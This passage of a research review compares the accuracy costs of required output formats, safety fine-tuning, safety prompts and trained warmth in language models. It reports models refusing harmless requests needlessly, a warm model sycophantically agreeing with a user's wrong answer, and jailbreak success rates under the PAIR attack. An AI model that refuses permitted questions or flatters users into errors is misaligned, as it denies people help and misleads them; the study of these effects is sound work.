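*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separates the two by running the same prompts with and without constrained decoding. It defines the format tax as the capability a model loses when it answers in a required format instead of free text. The paper tests six open-weight models and four closed ones with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles. A correct answer counted even if the model broke the format. The table gives averages over the three tests and the available formats, with the models' separate thinking mode off.

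| Model | Free text (%) | Change when asked (points) | Change when also enforced (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano (closed) | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano (closed) | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
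| Claude Haiku 4.5 (closed) | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (closed) | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

With the fullest prompt, which included a schema and examples, the format request alone lowered the open-weight models' reasoning scores by an average of 3.9 points. Constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6 points, even though it raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92% across all versions of the prompt.

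Enforcing the format in the decoder can also add a sizable loss, though. For mathematics in JSON, requesting the format lowered the six open-weight models' scores by an average of 6.6 points, and enforcing it lowered them by another 4.3. SmolLM3 lost 11.9 points from the request and another 10.9 from enforcement.

Three of the four closed models lost nothing on average when the prompt simply asked for a format. GPT-5.4-nano's average rose only because of the logic puzzles, where the required fields seem to have made it work more systematically; on the other two tests it lost about 1.4 points. It also did very badly when the software enforced formats other than JSON. In mathematics with enforced XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it often filled the answer field with a statement that it would solve the problem instead of a solution.

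The most likely reason for the open-weight models' losses is that requiring a format cuts their reasoning short. In 71% of comparisons, the formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one. Answers whose length changed most, in either direction, were the most likely to go from right to wrong.

If requiring a format makes a model reason worse, the model should do better when it reasons before it formats. Lee and colleagues tested this by having models either answer freely and then rewrite the answer in the required format, or use their thinking mode before writing the formatted answer. Compared with free text in the same mode, Qwen3-8B lost 8 points in mathematics when it reasoned and formatted in one pass, lost 1 point when it rewrote its answer, and gained 1 point when it used thinking mode. Across the open-weight models, rewriting gave significantly better results in 42 of 72 comparisons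 and worse results in 2. Thinking helped in 43 and hurt in 11.

Some of the gains from combining thinking with a rewrite are probably exaggerated. With thinking on, OLMo 3 7B's free-text score on the logic puzzles fell from 69.3% to 51.7%, perhaps because the model hit the 8,192-token limit before answering. The rewrite gives it another chance to finish.

Requiring a format also made writing worse. When Qwen3-8B had to write in LaTeX, a markup language for typesetting documents, a judge model rated its work 13.7 points lower than when no format was required, and 10.1 points lower with the markup removed. Having the model think first hardly helped. Having it write a draft without the required format and then rewrite it in LaTeX reduced the losses to 6.1 points with the markup and 2.5 points without it.

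### Three results that seem to conflict

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reached the opposite conclusion about where the loss of accuracy comes from. On 200 GSM8K problems with thinking off, asking for JSON changed the accuracy of three open-weight models by between −3.4 and +5.7 points. Enforcing JSON then lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 points for gpt-oss-20b (a noisier figure), and 25.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which fell from 80.5% to 55.2%.

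Enforcement came out as harmless or helpful when Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, tested eleven open-weight models using the same prompt and expected format with and without it. They also offer a proof. If Y is the correct answer and Z₁ to Z_T are the values of Z at each of its tokens, then:

p_C(Y) = p(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z is never greater than 1, so enforcing the format cannot make the correct answer less likely. The proof assumes that the format allows the correct answer and that the model's reasoning is already fixed. If the model still has to reason inside the format, enforcement can change the reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues accept that this could make the correct answer more or less likely.

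Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that formats hurt only when a model has little capacity to spare. On 100 hard mathematics problems, a long JSON schema left Claude Sonnet 4.6's accuracy at about 89% but reduced Claude Haiku 4.5's from 88.7% to 52.5% and GPT-4o-mini's from 62.3% to 34.3%. Fan did not test constrained decoding of a schema, so this result concerns the request and the interface.

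### What explains the disagreement

All but the last of these studies tested Qwen3-8B, so its scores are a useful place to compare them.

| Study and test | Free reasoning (%) | JSON requested (%) | JSON enforced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, MATH-500 | 84.0 | 74.9 | 68.4 |
| Verma, GSM8K | 90.9 | 95.1 | 93.9 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, GSM8K | 88.8 | 56.7 | 90.9 |

The 56.7% is low mostly because of how the answers were scored. Nguyen and colleagues marked an answer wrong if their program couldn't read it, even when the model had written correct JSON but wrapped it in a code block. When Qwen3-8B was asked for JSON without enforcement, only 62.6% of its output was readable. Dividing 56.7 by 62.6 shows that about 91% of the readable answers were correct, the same as with enforcement. For Llama 3 8B, the same calculation gives 72%, which also matches its score with enforcement.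 Enforcement therefore fixed the format and left the reasoning about as good as before. That matters a great deal to a developer whose software rejects malformed output, but it doesn't contradict the finding that enforcement fails to improve reasoning.

In the kidney bean example, the measured effect of enforcement depends heavily on how answers are scored. If only the exact label "unsafe" counts as correct, the model scores 40% with or without enforcement, which is consistent with the proof. If a lenient judge also accepts "safe only when cooked", the model scores 94% without enforcement and 40% with it.

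Nguyen and colleagues also set the software to allow only a certain kind of answer, such as a whole number or exactly four letters. The gains reached 17.4 points and were more consistent than those from enforcing the format alone, but this restriction supplies information about the answer that a format normally does not.

Their results agree with those of Lee and colleagues on the main point, that models do worse when they reason inside JSON than when they reason freely and add the JSON at the end. With enforcement in both cases, Qwen3-1.7B scored 63.4% on GSM8K when it reasoned inside JSON and 75.8% when it reasoned first. The larger and newer Qwen3.5-9B scored 91.9% and 93.9%. On the last-letter task, Llama 3 8B scored 2% inside JSON and 71% when it reasoned first.

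Scoring may also explain why requesting JSON seemed to help in Verma's test. A program that scores free-text answers can fail to find the final number. Elsewhere in the book, three rules for finding that number gave scores from 54.6% to 90.4% on the same answers. JSON puts the number in a labeled field, so a model could score a few points higher without reasoning any better. GSM8K is also much easier than MATH-500, so a format has less reasoning to disrupt.

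The 25-point loss in Llama 3.1 8B is harder to explain. Verma also tested enforcement on a task where the model has to pick a software function and fill in its inputs. The same Llama model chose correctly 55.5% of the time with or without enforcement, and wrote valid JSON even without it, so enforcement does not harm this model in general. A plausible explanation is that the format cut off its reasoning on the mathematics problems, but the chapter doesn't list the schema's fields, so we can't tell whether the model had anywhere to reason.

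A required format's effect on accuracy can depend heavily on whether it includes a field for reasoning. When Fan asked GPT-4o for JSON with only an answer field, its accuracy fell from 56.3% to 17.0%. Adding a reasoning field brought it back to 58.7%. Accuracy was even lower with the most restrictive interface, a function call. GPT-4o-mini scored 60% in free text but 10% when it had to submit its answer as a function call, because in practice it wrote the call without any reasoning.

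The decoder's effect also varies between models, even on tasks that need little reasoning. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (Matveev, 2026) tested 21 models on turning short descriptions into JSON records. Enforcement raised Qwen2.5-Coder-7B's first-try accuracy from 0% to 75% and lowered Hermes 4 405B's from 92.5% to 35%, while most models changed little. Fan also cites *The Constraint Tax* (2026), in which strict enforcement made all output valid but lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points. A developer therefore can't assume that the average loss of 1.6 points from the decoder applies to a particular model.

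### Capacity or room to write?

Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 36 points in Fan's main test and none in Lee and colleagues' tests. Most of the difference comes from the token limit. Fan's limit of 2,048 tokens cut off 49% of Haiku's JSON answers. When Fan raised the limit to 8,192, which Lee and colleagues also used, the loss shrank to 4.7 points. Fan's schema was also unusually demanding, with separate fields for understanding the problem, known values, the approach and a check of each step. With a simple schema, Haiku did slightly better than in free text.

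The GPT-4o-mini results better support the idea of limited capacity. None of the model's answers were cut off, but it still lost 28 points with the long schema, compared with less than 1 point with the simple one. When Fan asked for the same analysis in ordinary prose, the model lost about 9 points, so roughly 19 of the 28 points came from the format itself. Letting the model reason freely and write the JSON afterwards recovered 87% of the loss.

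Haiku and Sonnet had nearly the same free-text accuracy, so a model's ability at a task does not by itself predict how much a format will hurt it. Fan notes that on problems both models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku used 665. Perhaps models that rely on long written reasoning lose more accuracy when a format restricts it. Sonnet's resistance to formatting effects is also less certain than the main result implies. In a later check of the long schema, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes this to a change in Anthropic's service, but because only the long-schema scores fell, the format still lowered accuracy.

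### What training for a format does to reasoning

Training could in principle make a format so familiar that it no longer disturbs a model's reasoning. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) ran the most relevant experiment in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*. They trained two Llama models to follow complicated JSON schemas, using supervised fine-tuning for one version of each model and reinforcement learning for another. The reward in reinforcement learning came partly from a program that measured how much of each answer matched the schema and partly from a separate model. They then had the models answer ordinary test questions in JSON.

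| Model | Follows complex schemas (%) | GSM8K (%) | MATH-500 (%) | MMLU, general knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5 | 95.9 | 85.6 | 71.8 |
| after SFT | 60.6 | 89.5 | 63.8 | 67.0 |
| after RL | 79.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 | 70.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5 | 81.0 | 35.4 | 62.4 |
| after SFT | 56.5 | 82.9 | 44.4 | 61.5 |
| after RL | 72.5 | 84.2 | 43.2 | 58.0 |

In the larger model, RL taught the format better than SFT and preserved more of the model's other abilities. In the smaller model, both methods improved mathematics, but RL lowered general knowledge more than SFT did. Removing one set of collected JSON examples from the training data lowered the larger model's MATH-500 score after SFT to 46.0%.

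The mathematics scores may be unreliable. The untrained Llama 3.1 8B scored 85.6% on MATH-500, while GPT-4o, a much stronger model, scored 41.4%. The scoring program probably rejected many correct answers because of how the models wrote them, so part of the apparent loss after SFT could come from a change in notation. Lu and colleagues also encouraged models during RL to write reasoning comments inside the JSON, which the scoring program ignored, so some of RL's advantage may come from the extra room to reason.

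A more basic problem with using these scores to measure the format tax is that they are all for answers in JSON. If a score falls, the model may have become worse at mathematics in general or only at mathematics in JSON. Telling these apart requires scores for both free text and JSON, before and after training, and a neutral control trained on the same tasks in free text.

*Rec-R1* (2025) compares four versions of SFT on a product-search task, using Qwen2.5-3B. The version trained on JSON answers without reasoning scored 4.7 points higher on GSM8K than the original model, while the versions trained on written reasoning did worse at reasoning outside the task. So training a model to produce JSON doesn't necessarily make it worse at mathematics, and in this experiment the reasoning examples did more harm than the format.

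RL again seems to work better than SFT for teaching the format itself. In *RL-Struct* (2025), a model that had to answer GSM8K problems in JSON got the structure right 25.5% of the time before training, 58.2% after SFT and 85.4% after RL. These figures don't measure whether the answers were correct.

*STAGE* (2026) directly compares training a model to follow a format with enforcing the format during decoding. The task, extracting information from text into JSON, needs little reasoning. Training raised the share of perfectly correct outputs by 36 points. Adding constrained decoding to the trained model left that share unchanged and lowered the accuracy of individual values by 2 points. Once a model has learned a format well, enforcing it may bring little benefit and slightly reduce accuracy.

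### Are the closed models resistant because of training?

No experiment has shown that companies trained the format tax away, though they have a reason to, since they sell JSON output as a feature. Lee and colleagues say they can't distinguish the effects of training for structured output from those of broader post-training or scale, because they have no access to the models' weights or training data.

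The best clue that training, rather than general ability, helps a model reason well in a required format is GPT-5.4-nano, which did well with enforced JSON but very badly with enforced XML and LaTeX. On the same XML prompt, it scored 29.5% in mathematics, while its predecessor, GPT-5-nano, scored 86.7%. Lee and colleagues think OpenAI probably trained the newer model mainly on JSON. If general ability explained its success with JSON, changing the format should not lower its performance so much. But this is an inference from one model's failures under enforcement, and it does little to explain why three closed models did well when asked for a format without enforcement.

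Closed models may also lose accuracy on harder problems when a format is required. Fan tested Claude Opus 4.7 on 133 AIME problems, and its accuracy fell from 96.2% in free text to 91.0% in JSON. The model solved ten problems only in free text and three only in JSON, a difference small enough to be chance. With extended thinking on, the JSON score rose to 94.7%.

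## What do safety rules cost when they are instructed and when they are trained in?

Safety rules, unlike format rules, sometimes require a model to leave a task undone, so they can make it less useful in two ways. The model may get worse at tasks unrelated to the rule, such as algebra, and it may refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Studies of trained safety rules have focused on the first problem and studies of safety prompts on the second, which makes the two methods hard to compare.

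### The safety tax

Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, measured the first cost in three open-weight reasoning models with 32 billion weights each: s1.1, LIMO and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Other developers had made all three by training a Qwen model on worked reasoning, which also made it more likely to give harmful answers. On 1,000 harmful questions, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers 16.7% of the time, compared with 60.4% for s1.1.

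To restore safety, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned each model with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They compared two datasets. In DirectRefusal, which they built, the reasoning before every refusal is the same line, "I should not answer this question!" In SafeChain, each refusal follows several paragraphs of reasoning written by a larger DeepSeek-R1 model. The table shows the share of harmful answers and the accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

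| Model and measure (%) | Before safety training | After DirectRefusal | After SafeChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B, GPQA accuracy | 58.6 | 35.4 | 51.5 |
| s1.1-32B, harmful answers | 60.4 | 0.8 | 30.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, GPQA accuracy | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B, harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO 32B, GPQA accuracy | 49.5 | 34.8 | 41.4 |
| LIMO 32B, harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

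The researchers also tested s1.1 on mathematics, using MATH-500 and AIME 2024. Its average over all three tests fell from 63.4% to 56.3% after training on SafeChain and to 32.5% after training on DirectRefusal. The DirectRefusal training removed almost half of the model's accuracy and left it below the 40.8% that the Qwen model had scored before any reasoning training.

Safety training with SafeChain lowered LIMO's accuracy by 8 points, and its harmful answers became slightly more common. Huang and colleagues conclude that this way of building a model seems to force a trade-off between reasoning and safety, but LIMO lost accuracy without becoming safer. At least in that case, the training itself caused the damage.

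The study has no neutral control, such as a model trained on 1,000 harmless questions with one-line reasoning. This matters because a model that has imitated the same short reasoning 5,000 times may have learned to reason less about everything. *SAVeR²* (2026), which uses RL for safety training, also defines the safety tax without such a control.

### Does unfamiliar training data cause the loss?

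The DeepSeek model lost only one point on GPQA, or two questions, after training on SafeChain, though the training also improved its safety less. Huang and colleagues suggest the loss was small because a close relative of the model had written SafeChain's reasoning, so the text resembled what the model would have written itself. On this account, refusing harmful requests does little harm to a model's capabilities, and the damage comes from training it to imitate text unlike its own, which changes how it writes everything else.

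Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, give this idea a mathematical form. Let p be the model's original distribution of answers to a request, and α the share of those answers that a safety filter accepts. If r is a set of training answers that all pass the filter, treated as a distribution, then:

KL(r ‖ p) = −log α + KL(r ‖ p⁺)

KL measures how far one distribution is from another, and p⁺ is the model's own distribution with the rejected answers removed. The first term is unavoidable if the model is to be made safe, since it depends only on how often the model was already safe. The second term is zero if the model learns from its own accepted answers, and positive if it learns from another model's answers and those are distributed differently. The filter accepts nearly every answer to harmless requests, so a model that learns from its own answers to them hardly has to change.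 But the equation describes how far training moves the model, and Lee, Park and colleagues accept that this distance alone doesn't determine how much ability the model loses.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the idea directly in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before training s1.1-7B on a safety dataset, they had the model rewrite the dataset's reasoning and refusals in its own words. They did this with DirectRefusal and two other datasets of about 1,000 examples. In training, they updated all of the model's weights, as Huang and colleagues had done.

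| Training data | Reasoning, original wording (%) | Reasoning, model's own wording (%) | Safe answers, original wording (%) | Safe answers, model's own wording (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8 | – | 38.3 | – |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 | 99.5 | 96.3 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 | 98.4 | 98.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 | 98.4 | 98.4 |

The questions were the same and the models ended up about equally safe, so this is good evidence that much of the capability loss depends on how the training examples are written. The average for s1.1-32B also fell less with the rewritten data, from 68.4% to only 60.1%, compared with 47.0% with the original DirectRefusal data.

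It is weaker evidence that unfamiliarity causes the harm, because rewriting also replaces one repeated thought with many different ones. The largest gains came from DirectRefusal, which repeats a single thought, and R1-ACT, whose reasoning follows a fixed three-step plan. STAR-1, whose reasoning deliberates over written safety policies, gained only 3.4 points. Repetition may therefore cause some of the harm that Xie and colleagues attribute to unfamiliar text.

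Accuracy also fell as the model's answers to MATH-500 drifted away from its original ones. This is partly true by definition, because a model that starts getting problems wrong must be writing different answers.

Some scores are too low for lost knowledge to explain. After training on R1-ACT in its original wording, s1.1-7B scored 4.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, where guessing would give about 10%. The model must often have given no readable answer, either because it refused, used the wrong format or reached the 5,000-token limit. So we can't tell from the study how much reasoning ability the model lost and how much it still had but failed to show.

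### Lighter training and the model's own answers

Lee, Park and colleagues had the model write its training data from scratch. They preceded each harmful question with an instruction saying that the request was harmful and the model should refuse, and kept the answers that a safety filter accepted. They then removed the instruction and trained the model on those answers and its ordinary answers to harmless questions. The table compares this method with three older datasets on Qwen3-1.7B. The harmful-answer column averages their results on three tests. The last test, XSTest, consists of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

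| Qwen3-1.7B trained on | Harmful answers (%) | Reasoning (%) | Harmless questions refused (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 46.6 | 64.9 | 1.2 |
| Its own answers (ThinkSafe) | 22.5 | 64.4 | 2.0 |
| STAR-1 | 30.6 | 65.0 | 10.8 |
| DirectRefusal | 26.7 | 64.0 | 61.6 |
| SafeChain | 49.6 | 60.9 | 1.6 |

Training the model on its own answers halved its harmful answers and lowered its reasoning score by half a point. Training it on DirectRefusal lowered the score by less than one point, compared with 31 points for s1.1-32B, and STAR-1 didn't lower it at all, although other models or people had written both datasets. Training on unfamiliar text evidently doesn't have to harm reasoning much. The most likely reason for the difference is that Lee, Park and colleagues trained small LoRA adapters, while the two earlier studies changed every weight. Xie and colleagues also tried adapters,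 on a compressed version of s1.1-7B. After training on the rewritten data, the model gave 98.7% safe answers and scored 59.2% on reasoning, slightly more than before. Adapters trained on the original wording changed almost nothing, so the two kinds of data can't be compared fairly in that setting.

The adapters in ThinkSafe also left far more harmful behavior than full training did in the other studies. Some of the reduction in capability loss may therefore come from a smaller gain in safety, but the tests and starting models differ too much to estimate the share.

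Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that SFT causes some of the tax even when a model learns from its own answers, because SFT gives every token equal weight. They compared a model with a copy of itself that had read a safety instruction. Their predictions differed most in the first ten tokens of an answer, where the model starts to comply or refuse. *EOPSA* (2026) finds that about 8% of tokens account for 80% of this difference, so most of the tokens that SFT trains on have little to do with safety. In Fu and colleagues' method, the model writes an answer and the instructed copy corrects its probabilities token by token, which changes very little where the two already agree. With all weights trained, this method balanced safety and reasoning better than ThinkSafe's on five models, with the largest gains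 on the smallest ones.

This suggests that the models could already recognize many harmful requests and needed only a little training to respond to them safely. Ten training examples raised s1.1-7B's share of safe answers from 38.3% to between 88% and 98%. A developer who trains on a thousand examples may be doing more damage to the model's reasoning for little extra safety, but Xie and colleagues don't report reasoning scores for the models trained on ten.

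### Needless refusal

A model that refuses too much hasn't lost any ability, but it still fails to help its user. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) treats needless refusal and harmful compliance as two separate failures, and the results for Qwen3-1.7B show why needless refusal should also be counted separately from the safety tax. After DirectRefusal, the model refused 61.6% of harmless but alarming questions while losing only 0.9 points of reasoning. Mathematics problems contain nothing alarming, so a reasoning test can't detect this failure. After SafeChain, the model lost 4 points but almost never refused needlessly.

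Including harmless requests in the training data seems to be the easiest way to reduce needless refusals. Before safety training, s1.1-7B answered every harmless question in XSTest. It answered only about half after training on DirectRefusal or STAR-1, but 81% after training on R1-ACT, which contains both harmful and harmless requests and teaches the model to decide first which kind it has been given. When Xie and colleagues trained it on just ten of R1-ACT's harmful examples, it answered 44%. They don't give results for the rewritten data, so we don't know whether training a model on data in its own words also reduces needless refusals.

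These percentages are a poor measure of how often a model would refuse in ordinary use, because XSTest contains only questions written to sound dangerous. A typical question is how to "eliminate" jobs at a company.

### Training for a task can weaken safety

Training a model to reason at length can also make it less safe. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, found that models with 7 to 32 billion weights became less helpful and less harmless as they learned to reason at length, much as the Qwen model did when it became s1.1.

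RL may avoid this. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. Two models trained by SFT gave harmful answers about 25 percentage points more often than before. Models trained by RL, with a program checking whether each answer was correct, gave them about 3 points less often. RL raises the probability of approaches that succeed, so if those are no less safe than the ones that fail, safety should stay the same. The comparison is imperfect because both SFT models had 32 billion weights, nearly all of the RL models had 7 billion, and the two groups trained on different problems. But it suggests that a developer can sometimes avoid having to restore safety afterwards.

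### What a safety prompt changes

A system prompt that makes a model refuse more harmful requests may have made it better at recognizing them, or merely quicker to refuse anything suspicious. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated the two with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. If H is the share of unsafe requests a model refuses and F is the share of safe requests it refuses, then:

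d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. A higher d′ means refusals separate unsafe from safe requests more accurately, and a lower c means the model refuses more readily.

Researchers gave 13 models eight kinds of safety prompt, each in a vague, an explicit and a very explicit version. They measured how well each model told safe requests from unsafe ones (d′) and how readily it refused (c, which is lower when a model refuses more readily). Prompts that emphasized refusing gave a lower c than prompts that emphasized answering in every model, with averages of 0.302 and 0.553. At those averages, a model with a typical d′ of 2.37 would refuse 81% of unsafe requests instead of 74%, and 7% of safe ones instead of 4%. More explicit prompts also made models refuse more readily, but d′ hardly changed (2.36, 2.35 and 2.41 for the three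 versions). Because d′ differed far more between models than between prompts, it seems to depend mostly on a model's weights.

The models included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Gupta and Tanwisuth tested these three on only 28 to 30 requests each. The labels are also fairly noisy. A small Llama model labeled the answers, and it classed a surprisingly large share, about a third, as requests for clarification. A person checked 105 answers from the three frontier models and agreed with 69% of the labels.

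*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) split harmful requests into pieces and scattered them across a long text, so the model had to put them together. A prompt asking the model to consider the harm of the combined information improved safety in all three models tested, but its effect on harmless requests varied between models.

### The same policy in the prompt and in the weights

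OpenAI trains a written safety policy into its reasoning models, a method it introduced in *Deliberative alignment* (2024). To create training examples, it puts the relevant part of the policy in the system prompt, has a model reason about a request, and then deletes the policy from the example. SFT on these examples teaches the model both the policy and how to apply it. During the RL that follows, a second model that can read the policy scores the answers. OpenAI reports that o1 did better than GPT-4o and two competitors' models at both resisting harmful requests and answering harmless ones. The announcement doesn't compare o1 with the same model given the policy in its prompt instead of being trained on it, so it doesn't show what training added.

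Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, ran something close to that comparison on two open-weight models. They wrote a policy covering twelve kinds of harm. In one condition, the model was given the whole policy in its prompt and had to cite the relevant rules before answering. In the other, it was trained on 500 examples of its own reasoning about the policy, then answered without the policy in its prompt. The table shows how often harmful requests succeeded when asked plainly and under PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps rewording the request.

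| Harmful requests that succeeded (%) | No policy | Policy in the prompt | Policy trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, asked plainly | 0.6 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, PAIR attack | 44.4 | 78.3 | 38.0 |
| Deepthought-8B, asked plainly | 6.2 | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| Deepthought-8B, PAIR attack | 84.0 | 55.8 | 79.9 |

Neither method was consistently safer. With the policy in the prompt, Deepthought, which reasons before it answers, did better, but Llama, which doesn't, became much easier to attack. Jin and colleagues think that a long list of rules draws a model's attention to the harms on the list and away from others. The prompt may also have hurt Llama by making it write out an analysis it had never learned to write.

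Training had a clear advantage on harmless requests. Putting the policy in the prompt made every model tested, including Llama-3-70B, noticeably less helpful on XSTest, while training it in had a much smaller effect.

Training the models to follow a shorter policy with worked cases raised their refusals of harmless questions by 2 to 3 percentage points and lowered their scores in mathematics, general reasoning and knowledge by less than one point. An RL version reduced refusals of harmless questions to slightly below their original level and left the other scores almost unchanged. These small losses fit the evidence that light training on a model's own reasoning does little damage.

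The comparison is still imperfect because the prompt contained the full policy, while the training examples used only the part relevant to each request, and a stronger model had filtered out the bad examples. Jin and colleagues also don't report ordinary accuracy with the policy in the prompt, so their study can't show which method reduces ability more.

In *PsychoSafe*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) measured ordinary accuracy with a refusal rule that was either instructed or trained in. When a request involves suicide, drugs, weapons, violence or sexual crimes, the model should decline warmly, suggest a small helpful step and point to professional services. They put this rule into a long system prompt for Qwen3.5-27B, and separately trained a very small LoRA adapter on about 7,000 requests answered with 14 responses written by hand. They measured accuracy on MMLU, which tests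 general knowledge, and HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sentence that most plausibly continues a description.

| Qwen3.5-27B (%) | No system prompt | Rule in the prompt | Rule trained in |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy | 84.4 | 85.1 | 80.2 |
| HellaSwag accuracy | 63.8 | 57.1 | 64.1 |
| Unsafe XSTest requests refused | 59.0 | 78.5 | 17.0 |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 13.2 | 24.0 | 3.6 |

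Instructing the model lowered its accuracy on HellaSwag by 7 points, and training lowered its accuracy on MMLU by 4. Each method left the other score about the same. With a generic prompt saying only that it is a helpful assistant, the model scored 62.1% on HellaSwag, so the rule itself accounts for about 5 of the 7 points. Training has no equivalent control, and some of the MMLU loss may come from learning the same 14 answers repeatedly.

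The trained model seems to have become less safe on XSTest, yet it complied with none of 403 harmful requests from another benchmark, SORRY-Bench, where the original model complied with 17%. Barmina and colleagues attribute the low XSTest figure to the many unsafe requests that fall outside the five trained topics, but many of SORRY-Bench's 44 kinds of risk fall outside those topics too. A better explanation may be that the XSTest judge doesn't count the trained model's replies, which offer sympathy and helpline numbers, as refusals. In that case, the 3.6% refusal rate for harmless requests is also too low. When Barmina and colleagues read the answers that scored poorly for relevance, they found that the trained model had treated some harmless questions as emergencies, so someone asking a factual question could get a crisis message instead of an answer.

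### What the two sets of studies can and can't tell us together

Most of the studies measured needless refusals with XSTest, so we can compare their results roughly, though not exactly, because they used different models and judges. The PsychoSafe prompt raised needless refusals by 11 percentage points. Training Qwen3-1.7B on DirectRefusal raised them by 60 points, while training it on its own answers raised them by less than one. Careless training therefore risks more needless refusals than the prompts tested so far, but good training can cause fewer than a prompt.

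The safety tax has no such counterpart because neither Huang and colleagues nor Xie and colleagues tried a safety prompt. It is therefore unknown whether a prompt would have made s1.1-32B as safe as DirectRefusal did, or how much it would have reduced the model's reasoning ability. The models also differed greatly in how often they refused harmful requests to begin with, and a safety rule tends to appear less harmful to capabilities when it has little behavior left to change. Before safety training, s1.1-32B answered most harmful questions, whereas Qwen3.5-27B already refused 91% of requests on the five PsychoSafe topics with only a generic prompt.

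Most of these studies are also designed in a way that favors training. Lee, Park and colleagues, like Fu and colleagues, used safety instructions to produce their training signal, and they already knew which requests were harmful and chose the instruction to match. Some of the instructions that Fu and colleagues tried changed up to 78% of a model's responses to harmful requests from unsafe to safe. A developer can't put "this request is harmful" into a system prompt that every user's conversation will contain. The model has to judge which requests are harmful, and Gupta and Tanwisuth's results suggest that prompts do little to improve that judgment.

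For a fair test, researchers would take one reasoning model, such as s1.1-32B, and adjust a safety prompt and a training run until both left the same share of harmful answers. They would then compare how well the model reasons and how often it refuses harmless requests under each method, with a neutral prompt and a neutral training set as controls. The test would also need to include frontier models. Only the companies that own those models could run all of it, because outside researchers can't train the weights.

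## Does a tone or persona cost more when it is prompted or when it is trained?

Research on tone and persona comes closest to a fair comparison of prompting and training, which safety research lacks, because several studies use both methods to produce the same behavior in the same model. Accuracy often falls when a model adopts a particular tone, even though a friendly sentence can state the same fact as a cold one. Researchers disagree about whether the tone causes the drop.

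### Warm models make more mistakes

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, fine-tuned five models to sound warm: Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5 32B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o. For training data, they used 1,617 conversations shared by ChatGPT users, after having GPT-4o rewrite ChatGPT's replies in a warmer style without changing the facts. They tested each warm model and its original on general knowledge (TriviaQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), medicine (MedQA) and disinformation.

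The warm models did worse on all four tests. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points in medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 in general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tests, the researchers found an average rise of 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average rise on any of the tests. Still, 7 points is a large increase, because the original models got only 4% to 35% of the questions wrong.

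The loss also depended on what else the user wrote. The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and shrank to 5.2 when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it. When the user suggested a wrong answer, for instance that the capital of France is London, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. Agreeing with a mistaken user in this way is called sycophancy. The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) gives an example in which the question was who resigned as leader of the Scottish National Party in July 2000. The warm Mistral Small apologized for an earlier mix-up, told the user they were right and named John Swinney. The correct answer is Alex Salmond, whom Swinney succeeded.

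Standard tests would have missed most of this. Scores on MMLU (general knowledge) and GSM8K (school mathematics) barely changed, except that Llama 3.1 8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU. The models therefore seem to have kept most of their knowledge but used it less reliably in conversation. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. The evidence on safety is mixed, though. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) reports that training for warmth makes models easier to jailbreak, or trick into breaking their safety rules.

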